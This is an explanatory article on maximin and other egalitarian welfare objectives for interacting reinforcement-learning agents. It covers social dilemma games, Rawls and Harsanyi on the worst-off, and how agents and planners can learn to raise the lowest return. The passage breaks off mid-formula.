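# Maximin and egalitarian objectives for interacting AI agents

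## What is an egalitarian objective for a group of interacting agents?

An egalitarian objective for a group of agents depends on how rewards are distributed among them as well as on the total. The best-known one is to make the lowest reward in the group as high as possible. Others penalise gaps between agents or share part of each agent's reward with the others. The subject belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and it borrows heavily from welfare economics and political philosophy. It matters because agents that each pursue only their own reward often leave the whole group, including themselves, worse off than necessary.

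An agent here is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, such as a household whose agent competes with the neighbours' agents for slots at a car charger. After each action, the environment gives the agent a reward, which is a single number. The agent's return is the total of those rewards over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), before anyone adds a fairness term or transfers rewards between agents.

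The usual model of such a group is a Markov game. At every step the game is in some state, and all the agents act at once. Each agent then receives its own reward, and the next state depends on the current state and the agents' joint action. A payoff table, in which two players each make one choice, is the special case with a single state.

### Two games on paper

In a social dilemma, each agent can gain by defecting, yet all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. Two small games show the main varieties. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

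| Prisoner's Dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Chicken | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player defects whatever the other does, because defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two selfish players therefore get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone.

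In Chicken, a player's best choice depends on what the other player does. Defecting is better against a cooperator (4 rather than 3), and cooperating is better against a defector (1 rather than 0). So there are two equilibria in which one player gets 4 and the other gets 1, and the payoffs don't determine which player gets 4. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses by tossing a coin. If the other cooperates half the time, cooperating yields (3 + 1)/2 = 2 on average and defecting yields (4 + 0)/2 = 2, so neither player can improve by switching. But both players then average 2, and a quarter of the time they both defect and get nothing.

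Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use the same Chicken table, and a Prisoner's Dilemma with a temptation of 4 instead of 5. They separate two motives for defecting: greed, where exploiting a cooperator beats mutual cooperation, and fear, where mutual defection beats cooperating with a defector. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, while Chicken has only greed. Selfish play in the Prisoner's Dilemma reduces the total payoff from 6 to 2. In the lopsided equilibria of Chicken, the total is still 5 out of 6, and the harm is mostly that it is divided unequally.

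### Cleanup and Harvest

Payoff tables leave out time, space and learning. To study these, researchers mostly use two video-game-like environments. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) ran both with five players in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Each apple is worth 1 point in both environments.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field that depends on a separate river. Waste builds up in the river, and no apples grow once it passes a certain level. Each episode starts above that level, so no agent earns anything until one of them cleans the river. The agent that cleans loses time it could spend collecting apples, while everyone in the field benefits.

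In Harvest the apples are there from the start, but they regrow only near other apples. At each step, an empty spot has a 5% chance of regrowing an apple if three or more apples are nearby, 2% if there are two, 0.5% if there is one, and zero if there are none. A patch that loses its last apple therefore stays empty until the episode ends. An agent that leaves a ripe apple unpicked gives up reward, and the benefit goes to whoever picks there later.

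Agents in both games can also fire a fining beam. When it hits, the user loses 1 point and the target loses 50. Nobody receives the 50 points, so a fine can discipline a free-rider but immediately lowers the group's total score. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game that Harvest is based on. Agents in that game have a time-out beam instead, which removes the target for 25 steps without deducting points.

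Perolat and colleagues found that training selfish agents in the apple game at first made the group worse off. At the low point, the agents gathered fewer than half as many apples as they had at the start, when they moved at random, because they had learned to strip the patches efficiently. Returns recovered only after the agents learned to knock one another out of the game, which left fewer of them gathering apples.

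Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured the loss in *SocialJax*, a fast reimplementation of these and other dilemmas. With individual rewards, their learners had a mean return of 0 in Cleanup and 67 in the open-map version of Harvest. When every agent received the group's total as its reward, the same algorithm reached 970 and 420. They also found that agents had different motives for defecting in the two games. In Cleanup the motive was greed, because once enough others clean, an agent gets more reward by staying in the field, much as in Chicken. In Harvest it was fear, because restraint is pointless if another agent will take the last apple.

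Language models have the same trouble in these games. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, gave teams of five agents versions of both games with hidden rules to work out, and let them replay the same map five times. They tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol. In Cleanup, nearly every team left the cleaning to fewer agents as the trials went on, and in Harvest, every team ate all the apples in the orchard. When five different models played Cleanup together, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two others almost stopped. The apples kept growing, but Claude's return fell far below what it had earned among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained most. Each result rests on three sampled maps, so the smaller differences between models are weak evidence, but the pattern of one agent earning less because it cleans for the others is clear enough.

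### Scoring the outcome

Researchers describe such outcomes with a few standard measures. Total return (or the average, sometimes under the name efficiency) tells how much the group collected. The lowest return tells how the worst-off agent did. Equality, in the form Perolat and colleagues gave it, is one minus the Gini coefficient, the economist's index of income inequality:

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

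Rᵢ is the return of agent i and N is the number of agents. E is 1 when all returns are the same. When one agent gets the entire return, E is 1/N, which is 0.2 in a group of five. The measure becomes unstable when the total return is close to zero and is undefined when the total is zero.

A group can also score high on equality when every agent does badly. Take three possible outcomes for two agents: (10, 1), (5, 4) and (4, 4). Their equality scores are about 0.59, 0.94 and 1, so the measure ranks (4, 4) first, although (5, 4) is better for one agent and worse for neither. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) reports a similar problem in practice. Language models wrote programs to steer ten agents at once in a version of Cleanup where an agent loses a point each time it fires the cleaning beam. One automatic prompt-tuning method, which aimed to maximize the lowest return, could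 end up with every agent cleaning and none eating. Equality was 1.00, but the group lost 2.87 points per step. The method also failed by its own target, because agents that stood still would have scored zero.

An objective therefore requires a welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes based on all the agents' returns. Five such functions are common.

- Team reward, the utilitarian objective, is the sum or average of all agents' rewards, and every agent receives it as its objective.
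- The maximin objective is to make the lowest return as high as possible. It also goes by the name Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging a society by its worst-off members.
- Leximin is maximin with ties broken by the second-lowest return, then the third-lowest, and so on.
- Nash welfare is the product of the returns, or their geometric mean, which gives the same ranking. Its logarithm is the proportional fairness objective, as Fan, Tian and Peng (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, note.
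- Generalised Gini welfare sorts the returns from lowest to highest and takes a weighted average in which a lower return never has less weight than a higher one.

Applied to the three outcomes, with Gini weights of 3/4 on the lower return and 1/4 on the higher, they give the following.

| Objective | (10, 1) | (5, 4) | (4, 4) | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team reward (sum) | 11 | 9 | 8 | (10, 1), then (5, 4), then (4, 4) |
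| Maximin | 1 | 4 | 4 | (5, 4) and (4, 4) tie, then (10, 1) |
| Leximin | 1, then 10 | 4, then 5 | 4, then 4 | (5, 4), then (4, 4), then (10, 1) |
| Nash welfare (product) | 10 | 20 | 16 | (5, 4), then (4, 4), then (10, 1) |
| Generalised Gini | 3.25 | 4.25 | 4 | (5, 4), then (4, 4), then (10, 1) |

None of the five objectives ranks (4, 4) above (5, 4), so none rewards levelling down for its own sake. They differ on redistribution that lowers the total return. Going from (10, 1) to (4, 4) takes 6 points from the richer agent and gives only 3 to the poorer one, so team reward falls. Generalised Gini welfare with weight w on the lower return rises if 3w exceeds 6(1 − w), that is, if w is above 2/3. At w = 1/2 it is the plain average, and at w = 1 it is maximin, which rises with any transfer to the worst-off agent, however much is lost in the transfer, as long as that agent stays the poorer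 one.

*Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023) links these formulas through a second family, the power means. A power mean raises each return to the power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. It equals the average when p = 1, approaches Nash welfare as p approaches 0, and approaches the lowest return as p goes to minus infinity. According to *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the generalised Gini function approaches leximin as the ratio between each weight and the next grows without bound.

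Nash welfare can be impractical in these games because it requires nonnegative returns, and a single fine of 50 can push a Cleanup agent's return below zero. If one agent's return stays at zero, the product is also zero, whatever the others earn.

All five apply to returns, and applying them to each step instead can give a different result. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) uses the example of two players who want to go out together but prefer different shows. In each round, whoever leads gets 2 and the other gets 1. Over ten rounds with the same leader, the returns are 20 and 10, while taking turns gives 15 each and so raises the lowest return by half. Yet the lowest reward in any single round is 1 in both cases, so an objective that added up those minimums would rate them equally. Using whole returns makes learning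 harder, because past earnings affect what is best now. For Nash welfare, Fan and colleagues prove that even an approximately optimal policy is computationally intractable to find in general, including in problems small enough to write out as a table.

### Maximin the objective and maximin the strategy

Game theorists also use "maximin" in a different sense. A maximin strategy maximises the payoff a player can guarantee itself, whatever the others do. The player is concerned only with its own payoff.

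In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the maximin strategy is to defect, because defecting guarantees a player at least 1 and cooperating guarantees only 0. The maximin objective instead favours mutual cooperation, because it compares the lowest payoff in each outcome, which is 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 otherwise. In Chicken, both favour cooperation. Cooperating guarantees a player at least 1 and defecting only 0, so a cautious egoist cooperates to avoid the crash.

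In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) warned against confusing the maximin criterion of equity with the maximin rule for choosing under uncertainty. He called them "two very different things" and set out to defend the first without relying on the second.

### Who holds the egalitarian aim

A welfare function ranks outcomes, but a person or system still has to bring about the preferred one. The literature contains three arrangements for this, which are easy to confuse.

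The simplest case is a planner that controls all the agents. With the maximin objective, it picks mutual cooperation in both payoff tables, and no agent can refuse. Gallego's Cleanup programs are an example because one piece of code moves all ten agents. Gallego therefore describes the cooperation as joint optimisation, not as an equilibrium among self-interested players. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) also studies this case, with a central arbitrator that gathers the agents' preferences and assigns the resources.

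When different people train and deploy the agents, there is no common planner, but each agent can have an egalitarian objective of its own. Hughes and colleagues used inequity aversion, which penalises an agent for earning less or more than the others. Even if every agent has the same egalitarian objective, the result need not match the planner's. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma want to maximise the lower of the two payoffs. If one expects the other to defect, its best reply is to defect too, because that makes the lower payoff 1 instead of 0. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium, alongside mutual cooperation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the general point that a game in which all agents receive identical payoffs is an ordinary single-agent decision problem for a central planner but not for independent learners, who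 still need a way to settle which of several good joint plans to follow.

The remaining arrangement leaves the agents selfish but changes their incentives with a rule that moves rewards between them. Suppose the rule pools the two payoffs and splits them evenly. In both tables, a player who defects against a cooperator now gets 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperating, and cooperating is also the better reply to a defector. Cooperation often stays in each agent's interest even when agents keep more than half of their own reward. The largest fraction they can keep while this holds is the game's self-interest level. Some rules change something other than rewards. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi add a mediator that tries to raise the lowest return only by deciding who moves first in each round. Self-interested agents learn to act fairly because doing so lets them move first again.

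The same formula can serve as an agent's private objective or as a rule for redistributing rewards, but only the rule changes what the principals receive from a given outcome. When the outcome is (5, 0), one principal gets 5 and the other gets nothing, even if an agent values half of its partner's reward as its own. A rule that transfers half of each agent's reward to its partner would give each principal 2.5.

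Whether an egalitarian objective is robust therefore depends on the arrangement. A planner has no partner who could defect, but it may misjudge the agents' returns or optimise them badly. An agent with a private egalitarian objective can be exploited if its partner lacks one and can gain at the agent's expense by refusing to cooperate. A rule can work among entirely selfish agents, but only while someone enforces it and the agents cannot get around it by leaving or by misreporting what they earn or need.

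## Why give priority to the agent who does worst?

Maximin can give up much of the group's total return to raise the lowest individual return, so it needs a justification that the other agents' principals could accept. The best-known candidate comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) argues that people would favour the worst-off if they had to choose the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it. The economist John Harsanyi set up nearly the same choice and reached the opposite conclusion.

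### Rawls's argument

Rawls imagines people in an "original position," where they must agree, once and for all, on the basic principles of their society. A "veil of ignorance" hides from each person their class, their talents and what they want from life, so nobody can tailor the principles to their own advantage. The parties want to do well for themselves, but they don't envy others. Rawls claims that principles people would accept under these conditions are fair.

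The parties begin with an equal split, because no one can expect more than an equal share and no one has reason to accept less. But some inequalities, such as higher pay that covers the cost of training, can leave everyone better off than equality would. People without envy have no reason to refuse those gains. Those who gain least have a kind of veto, since they could insist on the equal split. The others must therefore be able to justify their larger shares to them. This reasoning leads Rawls to the difference principle, which allows inequalities in income and wealth only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. Equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take precedence over it.

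The veto alone doesn't lead to maximin. If an equal split gives two people 4 each, then (10, 5) and (7, 6) both leave everyone better off, and preferring the second requires a further argument. Rawls bases his on the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty, which picks the option with the best worst case. He agrees that the rule is usually a poor guide, but argues that it makes sense when the chooser has no sound basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum the rule secures, and might end up with an intolerable outcome under other options. He thinks the original position has all three features to a high degree, because the veil of ignorance hides the probabilities, his principles secure a satisfactory minimum, and rival principles might permit serfdom or other serious losses of liberty.

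### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, first applied the rule to everyday decisions. Someone with a dull job offer in New York and an excellent one in Chicago would have to turn down Chicago, however safe the flight, because dying in a crash is worse than having a dull job. His moral examples have the same form. In one, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one of them. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months. The difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although the other would gain far more.

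A case with five agents shows how extreme the trade can be.

| Policy | Returns | Lowest | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 10 | 82 |
| B | 10.1, 11, 11, 11, 11 | 10.1 | 10.82 |

Maximin selects B, in which four agents lose 89 each so that the fifth can gain 0.1. It would still select B if a thousand agents lost 89 each.

Harsanyi kept the veil but had the chooser assume an equal chance of being each person. With n people whose utilities are u₁ to uₙ, the chooser's expected utility is the average, (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n. A rational chooser therefore picks the society with the highest average utility, here policy A. Harsanyi also defended the assumption of equal chances on moral grounds, because it gives everyone's interests the same weight. He argued that someone who follows maximin behaves as if they were certain to end up in the worst position, and he saw no justification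 for such pessimism.

The two rules often agree. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Chicken, mutual cooperation has both the highest average payoff and the highest minimum, so people behind the veil would choose it on either view. But if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator in Chicken rises from 4 to 6, the lopsided outcome (6, 1) has an average of 3.5, which beats the 3 from mutual cooperation, but a minimum of 1. Harsanyi would then choose the lopsided outcome, and Rawls would choose mutual cooperation.

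Cousins shows that maximising the minimum and maximising the average are two ends of a scale. In his version of the original position, one player designs a world and an adversary then decides whom the designer becomes. If the adversary is free to choose, it always picks the worst-off person, so the designer maximises the minimum. If the adversary must give every person the same probability, the designer maximises the average. An intermediate case has two people and an adversary who can put a probability of at most 3/4 on either. The designer then maximises generalised Gini welfare, with a weight of 3/4 on the worse-off person and 1/4 on the other.

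Rawls replied that probabilities need some basis in fact, and that nothing the parties know supports equal odds. They are also choosing for their descendants, to whom they would have to defend a gamble on made-up odds. He also objected that Harsanyi's average combines the utilities of different people with different aims, so it isn't any single person's expectation. Harsanyi answered the first point by arguing that nobody can avoid probabilities, because every choice under uncertainty implies some. *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler, 2018) traces the disagreement to moral ideals rather than to a technical error on either side. On that reading, Rawls's set-up expresses reciprocity between separate people, while Harsanyi's expresses an impersonal concern for everyone's utility.

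Rawls and Harsanyi were closer in practice than their theories suggest. Rawls granted that the average-utility principle could come very close to his own if the parties were risk-averse enough. Harsanyi thought maximin was a useful approximation in fields such as income taxation, where it avoids detailed comparisons of people's utilities.

Rawls also considered a case much like policy B, in which a billion dollars for the rich depends on whether the poor gain or lose a penny. He replied that such choices don't arise in real societies, because equal liberties, open opportunities and competition rule them out. Even if that is true of societies, it is a weak defence of maximin as an objective for software, because an optimiser searches whatever outcomes its environment allows, and there may be no institutions to exclude policy B. A designer can keep the optimiser from choosing B by giving the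 lowest return a large but limited weight. If the other four returns share the remaining weight equally, B beats A only when the lowest return has more than about 99.9% of the weight.

### Is a population of agents like a society?

In a 1974 article, Rawls answered the medical example by limiting the scope of maximin. Harsanyi quotes him as calling it "a macro not a micro principle". On this view, it doesn't tell a doctor how to treat patients. Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept". The same choice arises when a country divides its medical budget between those who would benefit most and those who are most hopelessly ill, and he asked at what number of people the moral principle is supposed to change.

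That answer is good if size is the only difference, but Rawls had another reason for the limit. His principles apply to what he calls the basic structure of society, which includes the constitution, markets, property and the family. These institutions shape what people can expect from life from the start, and merit can't justify the resulting inequalities. He warned that the same principles might not work for private associations or smaller groups. Earlier, in *Justice as Fairness* (1958), he had applied his principles to nations, business firms and teams as well as human beings, counting all of them as "persons".

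Five agents that share an orchard for one episode look like the kind of small group Rawls later set aside. A single rule that divides loans or job interviews among the agents of everyone in a city looks much more like a basic structure, because it would affect people's prospects and they could hardly avoid it. Philosophers disagree about whether a private company's system could count as part of the basic structure. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (2024), some include only institutions with the legal power to coerce, while others go by how profoundly an institution affects people. Gabriel, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences that egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI in some settings and call for particular attention to the worst-off members of society.

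The case for protecting the worst-off is also much stronger when one principal's agent is always in the weak position. Rawls discusses an argument from the economist Francis Edgeworth, who thought that maximising the total on every occasion would probably serve each person best in the long run. Rawls objected that this works only if the decisions are many, small and independent, and if people change places more or less at random. Some groups of agents meet these conditions, though societies don't. If two agents play the modified Chicken game 100 times and a coin toss decides each time who gets 6 and who gets 1, each can expect about 350 in total, compared with 300 from constant cooperation, so even the less lucky agent will usually do better. But if the same agent gets 1 every time, it finishes with 100.

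Rawls's worst-off are people with poor prospects in life, but the agent with the lowest return in a task may well act for somebody rich. Raising that return would then not help the people Rawls had in mind.

### The levelling-down objection

Giving priority to the worst-off avoids an objection that equality faces, although people often treat such priority as a form of equality. Inequality falls when the better-off lose something, even if nobody gains. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself therefore has to say that a change from (10, 5) to (4, 4) is an improvement in one respect, although both agents are worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the levelling-down objection. An egalitarian can reply that the change may still be worse overall, since equality is only one value among several.

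The objection matters in practice for objectives that penalise gaps between agents. Suppose an objective takes the total return and subtracts k times the difference between the two agents' returns. Returns of (10, 5) score 15 − 5k and returns of (4, 4) score 8, so when k exceeds 1.4 the objective gives a higher score to the outcome that is worse for both agents.

Maximin does not prefer that change, because the lowest return falls from 5 to 4. At worst, maximin is indifferent when agents above the minimum lose something and nobody gains, and leximin avoids this indifference. Parfit's alternative was the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but never infinitely more, and a loss to one person that helps nobody is always bad. The priority view also avoids Harsanyi's objection if the extra weight is moderate, because a large enough loss to the better-off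 can then outweigh a tiny gain to the worst-off.

### What people choose

Experiments can test Rawls's prediction about what people would choose, though they can't settle which principle is right. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had small groups discuss several principles of income distribution and agree on one before the members learned their own incomes. Most groups wanted the highest average income subject to a guaranteed floor, and hardly any wanted to make the floor as high as possible. The result of this compromise depends heavily on where people set the floor. In the five-agent case, a floor of 10 would lead to policy A, but raising it to 10.05 would lead to B.

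In an experiment reported by the economists Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel in 2004, one member of a group of three chose how to divide money among all three, usually with little or nothing at stake personally. Concern for both the total and the lowest payoff explained the choices better than a dislike of inequality did. Participants knew their own position, so the results are evidence about ordinary preferences, not about choice behind a veil of ignorance.

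*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, where positions ranged from severely disadvantaged to highly productive. The other three members were bots, although most participants believed they were human. Participants decided whether the group's AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged members or collect as many trees as possible. Some chose before they knew their own position, and others chose afterwards.

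In the first study, with 239 participants, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high behind the veil. In two larger studies, with about 890 participants each, they were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high, and these are better estimates of the effect. When the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", they found no significant effect. That study had only 235 participants, but the word "disadvantaged" may have contributed to the effect in the other studies.

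Participants later moved to a new position and chose again, this time knowing what they stood to gain. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged but would now have profited from switching, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of the others. People who had chosen the largest harvest were less likely to keep their choice, and the veil made little difference to them (29% and 33%). In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether people mentioned fairness in their explanations accounted for 51.2%.

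These results support giving priority to the worst-off over plain maximisation, but participants couldn't choose to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, the option Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose most often. Participants were also instructing one assistant that served the whole group, so it was closer to a planner than to an agent with a single principal.

### Agreeing on a rule and following it alone

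Much of the philosophical work on AI alignment adopts Rawls's method without committing itself to maximin. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true moral principles. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, criticise two common aims for AI systems: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. In their view, both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and too little weight to the need to justify its conduct to them. They conclude that AI should follow principles that emerge from a fair process. That process might equally produce maximin or a principle that maximises the average subject to a guaranteed minimum.

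All these arguments concern a rule that people choose for everyone. For most of his book, Rawls assumes that everyone complies with the rule, and he leaves noncompliance to a separate theory. He also requires principles of justice to be stable, which means that people who live under just institutions should come to support them out of a sense of justice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains. A selfish agent trained by another company does not come to support a rule in this way.

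An agent that follows the maximin rule when its partner does not can therefore fail to reach the outcome that justified the rule. Behind the veil of ignorance, both players' principals would choose mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but cooperating with a defector only reduces the lowest payoff. In the original Chicken game, cooperating with a defector raises the lowest payoff from 0 to 1. But a partner that can count on this cooperation will keep defecting, and the principals will get 1 and 4.

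## How do agents learn to raise the lowest return in a group?

A selfish partner can spoil the result for an agent with a maximin objective, but learning can also go wrong when every agent has that objective. The agents may settle on a poor joint plan, and ordinary learning methods, which add up rewards step by step, are not designed to maximise a minimum.

### Two games with a shared aim

The table compares giving both players in each payoff table the lower of their two payoffs with giving them a team reward, here the sum of the two payoffs.

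| Outcome | Prisoner's Dilemma: lower payoff | Prisoner's Dilemma: sum | Chicken: lower payoff | Chicken: sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| One cooperates, one defects | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In Chicken, the maximin objective makes cooperation dominant, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other player does. Cooperating instead of defecting raises the lower of the two players' returns from 1 to 3 against a cooperator, and from 0 to 1 against a defector.

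Under the maximin objective, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a coordination game, in which the players have identical interests but need to make matching choices. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 3p on average and defecting yields 1 − p, so cooperating is better only when p is above 1/4. Two agents that start by choosing at random would therefore learn to cooperate. But if they have already learned to defect under selfish rewards, they will keep defecting after switching to the maximin objective.

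Leibo and colleagues distinguished two motives for defecting, greed and fear. The maximin objective removes greed, because exploiting a cooperator lowers the minimum, but it leaves fear, because cooperating with a defector also lowers the minimum. Guo and colleagues traced defection in Cleanup to greed and in Harvest to fear, so separate maximin learners may well find Harvest harder.

Team reward removes both motives and makes cooperation dominant in both tables, but this depends on the payoffs. In the modified Chicken game, where a lone defector gets 6 instead of 4, team reward favours one agent defecting, while maximin still favours both cooperating.

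### Which minimum?

Most tasks have many steps and some randomness, so "the lowest return" can mean several things. Suppose a planner has two steps, and at each step it can give 10 to one of two agents or 4 to each.

| Plan | Minimum of expected returns | Expected minimum return | Sum of the minimums at each step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agents take turns to receive 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A coin toss at each step decides who receives 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
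| One coin toss decides who receives 10 both times | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Both agents receive 4 at each step | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The minimum of expected returns averages each agent's return over all possible episodes, then takes the lowest average. The expected minimum takes the lowest return in each possible episode, then averages those. The sum of the minimums at each step again doesn't reward taking turns, and here it even gives a higher score to the plan that leaves both agents with 8 instead of 10. The minimum of expected returns has the opposite weakness, since it gives a single toss for everything the same score as taking turns.

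Researchers disagree about whether to maximise expected welfare or the welfare of expected returns. Fan and colleagues maximise expected welfare because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue that only the welfare of expected returns can guarantee fair treatment, since welfare functions are nonlinear. But nonlinearity explains only why the two measures differ, not why one is better. The choice should depend on how often the principals go through the task. If household agents compete for a car charger every night, luck evens out over a year, so the minimum of expected returns is a sensible target. If a system allocates school places once, a child who misses out gets nothing from having had a fair chance, which is a good reason to use the expected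 minimum.

The two measures also give different rankings in the modified Chicken game. If a planner tosses a coin to decide who gets 6 and who gets 1, the minimum of expected returns is higher than under mutual cooperation, but the expected minimum is only 1.

For separate learners, using expected returns has an awkward consequence. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi define minimum welfare this way, as the lowest of the agents' expected returns. Suppose that one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with probability x and the other with probability y. Their expected payoffs are

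1 − x + 4y − xy and 1 − y + 4x − xy.

The payoff difference is 5(y − x), so the player that cooperates more earns less. Cooperating more than the partner lowers the minimum by reducing the player's own payoff, and cooperating less lowers it by reducing the partner's. The best reply is therefore to match the partner exactly, which makes every matched level of cooperation an equilibrium. If both cooperate half the time, each gets 2.25, and neither can raise the minimum alone. In Chicken, every matched level from one half upwards is also an equilibrium, so cooperation is no longer dominant once the players can randomise and the objective uses expected payoffs. Team reward doesn't have this problem, because more cooperation by either player always raises the expected sum.

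### Keeping track of who is behind

Reinforcement learning usually relies on the return being a sum. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of whatever follows, so the agent doesn't need to know how it reached the current state. When the objective is the expected minimum return, the best action can also depend on the returns so far. If two agents have returns of 10 and 0, the next reward of 10 should go to the second agent, but if they have 0 and 10, it should go to the first, even if everything else is the same.

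Fan and colleagues give an example in which one of n users, chosen at random, receives 1 point. The agent must then give 1 point to every user but one. If it remembers who received the first point, it can leave that user out, and everyone finishes with 1. Without memory, it leaves out the right user with probability 1/n, and otherwise someone finishes with 0. Fan and colleagues calculate an expected Nash welfare of 1 with memory and 1/n without it. The expected minimum has the same two values.

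Memory makes no difference in this example if the target is the minimum of expected returns. Leaving out a user at random gives each user an expected 1/n from the first stage and (n − 1)/n from the second, for a total of 1. More generally, a policy that can randomise and knows the current state and time step can do just as well on expected returns without any record of past rewards. Siddique and colleagues state that the best action depends on past rewards whenever the welfare function sorts the returns, which is right for the returns agents actually receive but not for expected returns.

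If the agents need memory, a designer can add each agent's return so far to the state. The agents can then learn from an ordinary reward at each step, equal to the change in the lowest of these returns. When two agents take turns receiving 10, the reward is 0 after the first step and 10 after the second, which add up to the final minimum of 10.

However, the number of possible records grows with the length of the task. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes a memory in which older rewards gradually fade, so its size stays bounded however long the task lasts. But fading also means that an agent that did badly long ago loses its claim to compensation. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) adds that people often care about fairness during a process as well as at the end. When two agents take turns, their returns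 are equal after every second step and unequal in between, so a principal who might have to leave early has reason to care who goes first.

### The planner's linear programme

A planner that controls all the agents and knows how the environment works can find the highest possible minimum of expected returns exactly. Let q_h(s, a) be the probability that the environment is in state s at step h and the planner takes action a. The expected return of agent i is then

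Vᵢ = Σ_h Σ_{s,a} q_h(s, a) rᵢ(s, a),

where rᵢ(s, a) is the agent's reward. Because Vᵢ is linear in q, the planner can solve a linear programme:

maximise z, subject to Vᵢ ≥ z for every agent i.

Further linear constraints ensure that the environment can produce the probabilities in q. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) uses this programme and shows how to turn its solution into a policy. In state s at step h, the planner chooses each action a with probability proportional to q_h(s, a), so it doesn't need to remember past rewards.

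The expected minimum is much harder to maximise. Suppose a planner hands out items one by one to two agents who agree on what each item is worth. To make the lower total as high as possible, the planner must divide the items so that the two totals are as close as possible, which is NP-hard.

The linear programme also describes a contest between a planner and an adversary, like the one between designer and adversary in Cousins's version of the original position. The planner maximises the weighted sum Σ λᵢVᵢ, while the adversary shifts the weights λᵢ, which add up to 1, to whoever is worst off. In the solution, only agents with the lowest expected return can have positive weight.

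If a planner can serve only one agent at a time, and serving Ann's agent yields 10 while serving Ben's yields 6, it achieves the best possible minimum by serving Ann's agent 3/8 of the time, which gives both an average of 3.75. Now suppose the planner maximizes a weighted sum of the two returns. With weights of 3/8 for Ann's agent and 5/8 for Ben's, serving either one gives the same weighted return. With slightly more weight on Ann's agent, the planner would always serve her, and with slightly less, it would always serve Ben's. No fixed weights reliably produce the right split, so a learning algorithm has to keep adjusting them as one agent or the other falls behind. Fan and colleagues describe a practical version of this problem, in which engineers at an imaginary delivery company increase the reward for deliveries to neglected places and the system starts neglecting other places.

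If the planner doesn't know how the environment works, it has to learn by trial and error, and some episodes will go worse than necessary. Regret measures the total loss. For each episode, it takes the best achievable minimum and subtracts the minimum under the policy actually used. Mandal and Gan prove that their algorithm keeps this total within

Õ(H²S√(AT)),

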